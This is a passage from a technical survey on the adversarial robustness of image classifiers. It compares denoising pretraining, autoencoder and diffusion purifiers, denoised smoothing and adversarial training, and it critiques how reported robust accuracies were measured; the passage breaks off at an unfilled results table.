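You et al. conclude that denoising makes the classifier slightly more robust. The gain is one to three points under FGSM and nearly vanishes under PGD. AutoAttack, run on 5,000 images, found an adversarial example for every image that a model had classified correctly, so the true robust accuracy is very probably below 0.1%.

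The noise in pretraining had an average standard deviation of 75 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 19 times the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel. An encoder can therefore learn to see through very heavy random noise and still feed a classifier that a much smaller, chosen change defeats. (You and colleagues got much better results by keeping the decoder and denoising each image at test time, which is a different defence.)

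### Frozen features from a diffusion model

The main recent evidence in favour of denoising comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise of many strengths. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) froze a diffusion model trained without labels and trained a small classification head, either a single linear layer or a single attention layer, on the features of one of its inner blocks. At test time they added noise to the image before it entered the network, with more noise at higher timesteps.

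These are some of their CIFAR-10 results. APGD is the automatic version of PGD that AutoAttack includes.

| Head and timestep | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 | 81% | 61% | 60% | 4% |
| Linear, 30 | 77% | 49% | 41% | 5% |
| Attention, 50 | 81% | 34% | 33% | 46% |
| Attention, 90 | 73% | 39% | 44% | 56% |

Yagoda and colleagues highlight the 56% figure. But AutoAttack includes APGD, so on the same images and settings, accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than under APGD. In both attention rows, it is higher. The safest estimate is the lowest figure in each row, which is about 4% and 5% for the linear heads and 33% and 39% for the attention heads.

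Even those figures may be too high. The noise makes the classifier random, and Yagoda and colleagues do not mention averaging the attack's gradients over many draws. On CIFAR-10, 10-step PGD barely changed accuracy from the clean figure, which suggests that the attack was not working. Their ImageNet results, 46% for a linear head and 39% for an attention head, come from the same 10-step attack. The added noise is also itself a defence, so showing that the pretraining helps would require testing the same frozen features without noise against an equally strong attack.

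### Self-supervised training without a decoder

Much pretraining without labels now uses no reconstruction. Discriminative methods such as MoCo v3 instead train an encoder to give similar features to different crops or recolourings of the same image. Testing these methods shows whether learning from unlabelled images improves robustness without an autoencoder.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven of these methods with supervised training, using ResNet-50 encoders. Its ImageNet score averages many attacks, including universal perturbations, which add the same change to every image, so the score is much higher than an AutoAttack figure would be. The CIFAR-10 columns use only FGSM.

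| Pretraining | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10 under FGSM, frozen | CIFAR-10 under FGSM, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 72.0% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 31.0% | 67.0% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 68.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 33.0% | 66.9% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 27.6% | 77.8% |
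| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 79.9% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 37.9% | 67.3% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust than the supervised one on ImageNet, although only four of the seven self-supervised models were more accurate under attack, and their advantage was modest. MoCo v3 has the best record, since it also led in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, where it had a different architecture and had been fine-tuned. At least part of its robustness comes from details of the method, since the two earlier versions of MoCo lost 71% and 52% of their accuracy under attack, while MoCo v3 lost 46%.

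Such differences disappear at a standard budget. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with X-PhiNet, which learns to predict the features of one altered copy of an image from another. They attacked it with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, using a budget of 8/255 and 20 draws per gradient. Their results table lists robust accuracy as 0.17% with the pretraining and 0.31% without it, although their text attributes the 0.31% to the pretrained network. Either way, the pretraining gave an ordinary network no robustness.

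The same pretraining seemed to help an unusual encoder made of coupled oscillators, raising its robust accuracy from 65.0% to 76.6%. But adversarial examples transferred from an undefended ResNet-50 cut the pretrained model's accuracy to 70.6%. When a black-box attack like this one beats a white-box attack, it is a standard sign of misleading gradients, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. The gain from pretraining is therefore uncertain even for this encoder.

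### Freezing against fine-tuning

In the CIFAR-10 columns above, all eight encoders withstood FGSM better after fine-tuning than when frozen. If pretraining gave an encoder some insensitivity, we would expect the opposite, because freezing should preserve it and fine-tuning should reduce it. The supervised encoder ranked first and SwAV last when frozen, and they swapped places after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder was again first when frozen but third after fine-tuning. FGSM is too weak an attack to settle whether fine-tuning makes the encoders more robust, because fine-tuning might only have made the gradients less useful for a single step.

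Çağatan and colleagues used a wider set of attacks and data sets to measure how well a model's drop in accuracy under attack on ImageNet predicts its drop on a new task. For attacks computed separately for each image, the rank correlation was 0.79 with frozen encoders and 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, it was still 0.88 after fine-tuning. Correlations from eight models are rough, but they suggest that a pretrained encoder's measured robustness is a poor predictor of its robustness to per-image attacks after fine-tuning.

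The only direct comparison for a masked autoencoder appears to be a side result in Liu and colleagues' work. They used a large pretrained masked autoencoder to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and tested it with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on three of AutoAttack's four attacks, since the fourth needs more than two classes.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Reduced AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
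| Frozen | 99.5% | 19% | 2.1% |
| LoRA | 98.4% | 34% | 8.4% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 99.4% | 64% | 21.0% |

Fine-tuning again looks better than freezing, but all three classifiers are easy to fool, since random guessing would score 50% on two classes. The gap between 64% and 21% also shows that PGD missed many adversarial examples. LoRA made almost no difference under PGD on the full CIFAR-10 or on ten ImageNet classes. Liu and colleagues' main text describes both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning on this task, but their appendix mentions only the adversarial kind, so the results in the last row, including the 21%, may not be for ordinary fine-tuning.

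The set-up may also hide the weakness that Huang and colleagues found. The attacker alters a 32-by-32-pixel image, which the system then enlarges sevenfold in each dimension, so the changes reach the encoder without fine detail.

The length of fine-tuning may affect robustness as much as the number of weights it changes. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-Base on five data sets and attacked it throughout training with PGD at 1/255. On the object images of Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy settled near 90%. Full fine-tuning gave a slightly better balance of accuracy and robustness than a frozen encoder on all five data sets, and methods that change only some of the weights often did better than both. The encoder had learned from labelled images,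 so these results do not show what happens to features learned by reconstruction. They suggest saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and attacking several of them, because the last one may be the easiest to fool.

There still seems to be no controlled test of freezing against fine-tuning for autoencoders. It would require pretraining one architecture twice on the same images, once to reconstruct them and once to predict their labels, then testing each encoder both frozen and fine-tuned. A third encoder, with all its weights trained on the labels from a random start, would show what pretraining adds. The attack budgets should start well below 1/255, because at 4/255 the fine-tuned models of You and colleagues all scored zero, which would hide any difference between them.

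## Placing an autoencoder in front of the classifier

An autoencoder that keeps its decoder can also act as a filter, so that the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original image. These filters undo most adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, but they do much worse when the attacker targets both. Better attacks have cut several published accuracies by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points. One version comes with a proof of robustness, but it covers only small $L_2$ changes and needs thousands of runs per image.

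### Gu and Rigazio's stacked networks

Gu and Rigazio first tried filters with no learned parameters. A slight Gaussian blur cut the error rate on their existing MNIST adversarial examples from about 100% to between 44% and 68%, depending on the classifier.

They then trained four autoencoders to undo attacks, one on the adversarial examples made for each of their four classifiers. Each autoencoder had hidden layers of 256, 128 and 256 units, and had to return the original training image whether it received the adversarial version or the original itself. They tested all four autoencoders on adversarial versions of the test images.

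The filters greatly reduced error on these old examples, to between 2.2% and 2.7% when the autoencoder had trained on attacks against the same classifier, and to between 2.2% and 9.2% when it had trained on attacks against another one. Even an ordinary denoising autoencoder, trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 instead of adversarial examples, cut the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

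Gu and Rigazio next treated each autoencoder and its classifier as a single network and ran their attack again.

| Classifier | Clean error, alone | Clean error, with filter | Error on old examples, with filter | Distortion, alone | Distortion, with filter | Change in distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 1.77% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 | −42% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 1.65% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 | −41% |
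| Softmax on an autoencoder | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 | −56% |
| Convolutional network | 0.90% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 | −60% |

The filter made all four classifiers easier to fool, and the two that had been hardest to fool became the easiest.

A filter $A$ is one more differentiable layer, so the attacker can follow the gradient through it with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,A(x),y)=J_A(x)^\top\,\nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\Big|_{z=A(x)} .$$

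Here $J_A(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the image. This explains why new adversarial examples exist, but not why they are closer. The distance from an image to the boundary is roughly the classifier's margin on that image divided by the length of the margin's gradient. The filter barely changed clean error, so it probably left most margins about the same. The drop in distortion would then mean that the gradient became 1.7 to 2.5 times as long, because the filter amplified some changes to the image before they reached the classifier.

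The autoencoder learned the right output only for clean images and one set of altered copies, and its training did not constrain how it responded to other changes. Because of its 128-unit layer, it ignores small changes in at least 656 of the 784 independent directions in which an image can vary. The attack used the remaining directions. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots because it was trained without reference to the classification task, so they trained their Deep Contractive Network end to end.

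The old examples were also easy to repair because they lay just across the decision boundary, so a small shift was enough to restore the correct label.

### MagNet and the secret autoencoder

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines a filter with detectors that can reject an image. A detector passes the image through an autoencoder trained on clean images and measures the reconstruction error $\|x-A(x)\|$. If the error exceeds a threshold, MagNet does not classify the image. For MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images. For CIFAR-10, they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for its reconstruction.

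Images that pass go through an autoencoder called the reformer, and the classifier labels the result. The two parts are meant to be complementary, since a large perturbation should raise the reconstruction error and the reformer should remove a small one.

MagNet's accuracy on MNIST was above 99% for nine of ten attacks and 92.0% for the tenth, an $L_0$ attack. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 76% to 100%. Rejected adversarial examples counted as correct in these results, and three of the MNIST attacks were so weak that the classifier's accuracy stayed above 90% without a defence. On clean images, MagNet reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

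The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier but nothing about MagNet. Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet was robust to white-box attacks. When they attacked the reformer and classifier together on CIFAR-10, without the detectors, accuracy fell to 0% for seven of eight reformers and to 0.1% for the other.

They responded by keeping the autoencoder's weights secret. They trained eight reformers with a loss term that penalised similar outputs, and picked one at random for each test. An attack built on one reformer left accuracy above 90% on the others. When the attacker and defender each chose a reformer at random, accuracy was about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight and otherwise fails on about 92% of images. This figure applies only to an attacker who prepares for a single reformer.

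Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, dropped this assumption. Their attacker knows the classifier and the design of MagNet but not the weights of its autoencoders, so trains 32 autoencoders of their own and looks for one change that gets past all of them:

$$\min_r\;\|r\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x+r)\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(0,\,D_j(x+r)-\tau_j\big).$$

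$R_j$ and $D_j$ are the attacker's reformers and detectors. The loss $\ell$ is zero once the classifier scores the target label highest by a set amount, and the last term is zero once no detector flags the example. The attacker's thresholds $\tau_j$ reject 1% of clean images, ten times as many as MagNet's, so the example has a safety margin against detectors with different weights.

| Images | Success without MagNet | Success with MagNet | Average $L_2$ distortion without | Average $L_2$ distortion with |
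|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet therefore made the attacker change images by 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10. This makes attacks only slightly harder, and an attacker who had the actual weights would need no larger an increase. Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a filter trained as part of a generative adversarial network. Its reconstructions of their MNIST adversarial examples were at a distance of 5.8 from the original images, compared with 4.3 for the examples themselves. The filter had enlarged the perturbation, much as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders seem to have done.

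An attacker who doesn't know about MagNet can still get past it by choosing a different norm. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack that penalises both the $L_1$ and the $L_2$ size of the change. At each step, the attack resets any pixel that has changed by less than a threshold and shrinks the other changes by that threshold, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most. They built the examples on the undefended classifier. About 90% got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 10% and 52% for a pure $L_2$ attack.

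The comparison between the two attacks is uneven because, on CIFAR-10, the successful $L_1$-based changes had an average $L_2$ length of 0.81, over six times that of the $L_2$ attack. Lu and colleagues also trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original results, so their copy may have been weaker. Even so, the $L_1$-based attack and the 32-autoencoder attack together leave little reason to rely on keeping the filter secret.

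### Denoising with the pretrained decoder

You and colleagues returned to the filter in 2023 with a much stronger autoencoder. When their pretraining by denoising barely helped a fine-tuned classifier, they kept the decoder and used it at test time. Their defence adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image, reconstructs the image with the pretrained encoder and decoder, and classifies the result:

$$\hat y=C\big(g(f(x+\sigma\epsilon))\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

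The classifier $C$ is a second copy of the encoder, fine-tuned on denoised images so that it adapts to their slight blur. The noise level $\sigma$ can be changed without retraining, provided pretraining covered a range of levels. An autoencoder pretrained at one level reconstructed images badly at others.

The table gives their ImageNet results at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Noise levels are on the 0 to 255 scale.

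| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder as the filter, hiding 75% of patches | 45.0% | 36.4% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| Denoising autoencoder as the filter, $\sigma=70$ | 78.7% | 53.7% | 34.6% | 23.2% |
| Denoising autoencoder as the filter, $\sigma=140$ | 70.7% | 53.1% | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training from a random start | 57.0% | 39.9% | 24.3% | 19.5% |
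| Adversarial training from a masked autoencoder | 69.7% | 51.8% | 39.7% | 34.6% |

Without the filter, AutoAttack had reduced the same pretrained networks to 0% accuracy. With it, the denoising autoencoder matches the adversarially trained network and has slightly higher clean accuracy. The 0.9-point difference under AutoAttack is within sampling error, about 1.3 points either way for 5,000 images. You and colleagues note that newer recipes for adversarially training transformers do considerably better than theirs.

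They argue that the noise overwhelms the perturbation, since at $\sigma=140$ it is 35 times as large as the attacker's change to any pixel. This per-pixel comparison is misleading, as it was in the noise tests on MNIST. A change of 4/255 to all 150,528 values has an $L_2$ length of about 6.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.55 (140/255) along that direction. The perturbation is still clearly present after the noise is added, so the defence works only if the denoiser removes it.

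It is harder to judge whether the attack was strong enough. The adversarially trained network was tested more reliably than the filter, because it gives the same output every time and AutoAttack is reliable on such networks. The filter is random, so You and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which was a reasonable choice in early 2023. This attack was stronger than PGD, their other iterated attack, but PGD had only ten steps, so the comparison is weak evidence that AutoAttack was strong enough. In the defence's favour, it uses a single pass through the decoder, which makes exact gradients easy to compute. Even so, 33.7% is only an upper bound, and the results for diffusion models give a specific reason to think a better attack would lower it.

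### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

A diffusion purifier also cleans the image before it reaches the classifier, but uses an image generator instead of an autoencoder. It adds noise to the image, and the generator then removes the noise in many small steps. Too little noise leaves the adversarial perturbation in place, and too much destroys the object in the image. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the standard example.

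DiffPure's many denoising steps make it hard to attack. Ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every step, which can exceed a GPU's memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recovering the gradient from a second differential equation, but the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Other researchers used BPDA and treated the purifier as the identity in the backward pass.

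A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, built a better attack by computing gradients through this shorter process, which fits in memory, and using them to attack the full one. Where memory allowed, they backpropagated through the defence itself. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws of the noise. All results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

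| Defence | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| ADP (an earlier purifier) | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| GDMP (a guided diffusion purifier) | 75.6% | – | 24.1% |

The same PGD attack using the adjoint method had left DiffPure at 74.4% accuracy, so inaccurate gradients alone accounted for 28 points. DISCO, a filter that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.2% under BPDA to 0%.

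AutoAttack was less effective than plain PGD against both purifiers on which Lee and Kim compared them. This is probably because AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to changes in the loss, which are partly due to chance when the defence is random. The same could be true of You and colleagues' filter, which still needs to be tested against PGD with hundreds of steps and at least 20 random draws per step.

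Later work confirmed the lower figure for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient with checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, and measured 45.8% robust accuracy and 90.5% clean accuracy. The difference between 45.8% and 46.8% is within the sampling error, which is about four points because studies of purifiers usually attack only 512 images. Making the reverse process deterministic lowered robust accuracy to 41.2% and raised clean accuracy to 93.5%. *ADBM* attributes the drop in robust accuracy to the missing randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the original gains as overestimates.

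*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA is so weak here because the identity approximates blurring and JPEG compression well, but not a diffusion purifier, which alters even clean images in structured ways. The paper also found that purifiers mostly smooth a perturbation into a consistent response and seldom reverse it, although the original idea was to move the image back to where it came from.

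The choice of attack can decide which kind of defence looks better. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), adversarial training did better than purification under PGD with averaged gradients but worse under AutoAttack. A fair comparison uses each defence's lowest accuracy across the attacks.

Newer purifiers have undergone the stronger test, though not always in full. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) used 200 steps of PGD with averaged gradients from the shortened process, plus 100 steps each of BPDA and AutoAttack, but cut the attacks to 20 steps on ImageNet. *NADD* (2026) averaged over 20 draws. Both attacked 512 images. The tests are this small because diffusion defences need a lot of computation, which *Keep It Real* (2025) names as a major drawback. The defender also has to run the heavy purification process on every image.

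### A masked autoencoder as purifier

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a masked autoencoder in another way. They found that small adversarial changes greatly disturb its attention, that is, which visible patches it consults to fill in a hidden one, and so raise its reconstruction error. Their purifier therefore doesn't output the reconstruction. It adjusts the image itself, in small steps, to make the reconstruction error fall:

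$$x^{s}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{s-1}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big)\Big).$$

Here the defender runs PGD, with reconstruction error in place of the classification loss. They applied this to an ordinary masked autoencoder and to MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained with hidden patches. In a second version, they used the labels to fine-tune the purifier on adversarial examples made against the whole system, which is a form of adversarial training. They tested against the 200-step PGD attack with 20 draws per gradient, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

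| Purifier | Clean | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 88.6% | 78.9% | 40.7% | 40.5% |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 90.1% | 80.2% | 47.2% | 45.2% |
| MaskDiT | 92.0% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 50.6% |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 85.4% | 75.8% | 62.1% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, the fine-tuned MaskDiT purifier reached 36.9% under PGD, with 79.5% clean accuracy.

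Dou and colleagues compare the 75.8% with 63.4% for an adversarially trained network. Under the lowest-figure rule, the purifier scores 62.1%, slightly below that network. The 62.1% is also the best result from four settings for the number of diffusion time steps. The settings on either side gave 51.3% and 58.2%, so the 62.1% may be partly due to luck.

The sign function in the update raises a more serious doubt. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so an exact gradient treats each purification step as adding a constant and omits how the purifier responds to a change in the image. Except at clipped pixels, this gradient is the same as the one BPDA gives with the identity as stand-in. If the purifier is implemented as described, the exact-gradient attack and BPDA should therefore give similar results, yet they differ by 23 points for the fine-tuned MaskDiT. An evaluator should replace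 the sign with a smooth function, such as a steep tanh, in the backward pass and attack again. Dou and colleagues did test one attack of their own, designed to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low, but it was weaker than the standard one.

The method is also slow. With batches of 32 images on one A40 GPU, the unmodified masked autoencoder took 18 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 32 seconds on ImageNet. DiffPure took 12 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 82 seconds on ImageNet.

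### Training the filter to resist attack

The filters so far protect one classifier. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the aim is to protect a large pretrained model that is too expensive to train adversarially. The filter is a small masked autoencoder, with a fixed half of the patches hidden, and it trains on

$$\min_{f,g}\sum_x\Big[\|g(f(x))-x\|^2+\lambda\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{con}}\big(f(x+r),f(x)\big)\Big].$$

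The contrastive loss $\ell_{\text{con}}$ uses the attacked image as the altered copy whose features should match the original's. This training needs no labels and leaves the large model unchanged. Afterwards, only a new linear layer on top of that model is trained on the task.

The attacks followed the gradient through the whole pipeline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a frozen masked autoencoder as the large model, the results were:

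| Filter | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| Trained on reconstruction only | 90.9% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Trained with the contrastive loss | 79.3% | 48.0% | 40.3% | 66.1% |

Training the autoencoder on reconstruction alone barely improved robustness. Nearly all the gain came from the loss term that trains on adversarial examples. That term also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 12 percentage points.

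The AutoAttack column can't be a correct measure of robustness, because it shows higher accuracy than 20-step PGD in every row, including the one with no filter and no randomness, where AutoAttack should have been clearly the stronger attack. Something probably went wrong in those runs. PGD had not converged either, since going from 10 to 20 steps lowered the contrastive filter's robust accuracy by eight points. Its true value is at most 40% and may be well below that. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the extra ten steps lowered the reconstruction-only filter's robust accuracy from 93% to 68%.

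On the easier task of telling aeroplanes from cars, Liu and colleagues were able to fine-tune the whole large model adversarially. The fine-tuned model had 95% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 80% for the filter with an ordinary linear layer. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 99.3% against 96.7%. The filter's advantage is that it needs less compute.

### Denoised smoothing

Adding noise and then denoising can yield a proof if the system votes over many draws. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier $C$ with one that returns the label $C$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser $D$ in between:

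$$G(x)=\arg\max_y\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[C(D(x+\delta))=y\big].$$

Suppose the winning label has probability $p$ at $x$. Moving the image by $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the probability can't fall arbitrarily fast. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that it stays at or above

$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|r\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

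where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority while this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also states that a certificate needs $p$ above 0.5. The bound is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. If the boundary lies at a distance $d$, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, and the formula gives $R=d$.

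With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. No perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below 0.64 can change the label.

| Probability $p$ | $R$ at $\sigma=0.25$ | $R$ at $\sigma=0.5$ | $R$ at $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers $p$. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, and before denoisers were used it had to be trained on noise. The denoiser lets an existing classifier be used without this training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the certificate remains valid. The theorem assumes nothing about the function that receives the noisy image, so it also applies to a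 denoiser followed by a classifier.

Diffusion models are now the usual denoisers. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the procedure. Each time step $t$ of a diffusion model has a constant $\alpha_t$ and corresponds to noise with variance

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

One picks the step that matches the chosen $\sigma$, adds the noise, multiplies the image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, denoises it and classifies the result. For $\sigma=0.5$, the matching step has $\alpha_t=0.8$. Many diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the noise to 1 and makes the correct $\alpha_t$ 0.5. Using the step for 0.8 with these models would give the denoiser noisier images than those it was trained on at that step. The certificate would still hold, but $p$ would drop.

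Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced this use of diffusion models in 2022 and certified 71% of ImageNet images at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. LipNeXt, the 2026 network with a known Lipschitz constant, certifies 41.2% at a smaller radius of 0.14. LipNeXt's guarantee comes from one run of the network, whereas smoothing only estimates $p$, so its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The 2022 set-up is still a common baseline. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same diffusion model and a classifier that labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Comparing that figure with the 71% certified at a radius of 0.5 gives a rough idea of the loss in accuracy. The 2025 study also tested denoising each noisy image five times and taking a vote. This raised certified accuracy by increasing $p$ on easy images, but lowered clean accuracy.

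Estimating $p$ takes a lot of computation. If all of $n$ noisy copies get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For 1,000 copies that is 0.9931, and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ can't exceed 1.23. For 100,000 copies the maximum radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation raises it by 55%. Each copy has to pass through the denoiser as well as the classifier. Removing the noise step by step multiplies the computation again, so the 2022 method denoises in a single step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* certified only 250 images.

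The proof also covers only changes far smaller than those used in attacks on purifiers. You and colleagues' filter has all the parts of denoised smoothing except the vote. With the vote added, an image with $p=0.9$ would have a certified radius of 0.70 at their heavier noise level, $\sigma=0.55$. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, that radius guarantees safety only against changes of up to 0.46/255 per value. They attacked the filter with changes of up to 4/255, almost nine times as large.

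## Comparing the partial defences with adversarial training

Other defences are usually compared with adversarial training, and You and colleagues' denoising filter performed about as well as one version of it. Adversarial training works like ordinary training, except that an attack alters each batch of images before the network learns from it. It doesn't change the architecture or add anything at test time.

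### The algorithm and its cost

For every batch, the training program does the following:

1. It picks a random change $r^0$ within the budget for each image.
2. It takes $K$ steps of PGD against the current weights, which gives a change $r^K$ that raises the loss.
3. It holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+r^K,\,y).$$

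The attack starts afresh on the next batch, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

The usual setting on CIFAR-10, which Mądry and colleagues used, lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255 in either direction, with seven attack steps of 2/255. These steps can move a value by 14/255 in total, within a range 16/255 wide. If the starting point is uniformly random, the probability that a value can reach a given end of its range is therefore 7/8.

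The weight update would be exactly right if PGD always found the worst allowed change. PGD finds a strong change that may not be the worst, so the loss used in training can be somewhat below the true worst case. If the inner attack is much too weak, the network can learn to resist that attack and no others. This happened to a wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. It had 90.3% clean accuracy and about 95% accuracy under two of their attacks, but 0% under two others.

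Each PGD step needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to the pixels. The weight update needs another pair, so adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight pairs of passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that makes 400,000 pairs per epoch instead of 50,000.

Seven-step adversarial training takes somewhat less than eight times the compute of ordinary training, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. Suppose the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight gradients each take one unit of compute. An ordinary update then takes three units and an attack step two, so seven-step training takes $(7\times2+3)/3\approx5.7$ times as much compute as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment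 Studies*, put ten-step training at nine times the compute of ordinary training. The same calculation gives 7.7 for ten steps, but their loss also needs passes over the unaltered images, which would account for the difference.

Single-step adversarial training takes much less compute than multi-step training. *Make Some Noise* (2022) compares N-FGSM, a one-step method that needs two forward-backward passes per batch, with ten-step PGD training, which needs eleven. On a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the standard width), robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 was 49.5% with N-FGSM and 52.6% with PGD. At 16/255, the gap grew to 7.5 points.

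Low-compute adversarial training can also fail completely even when clean accuracy is high. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain FGSM training at 12/255 produced networks with 80.2% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack. In *Make Some Noise*, networks trained with two PGD steps also fell to 0% robust accuracy at 16/255. Anyone using these methods should attack the network with many-step PGD at intervals during training.

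### Results since 2017

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on single-step FGSM examples in 2014, and three years later Mądry and colleagues used the multi-step PGD attack instead. Their wide CIFAR-10 network kept at least 45.8% accuracy under each of their own attacks, while the same network trained normally fell to 3.5%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracy only to 44.0%, according to RobustBench's 2020 leaderboard, a small drop compared with those of other defences of the time.

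The table lists some later results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255, taken from the current *RobustBench* tables by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. The size of the last network is extrapolated from smaller networks of the same width.

| Network | Weights | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
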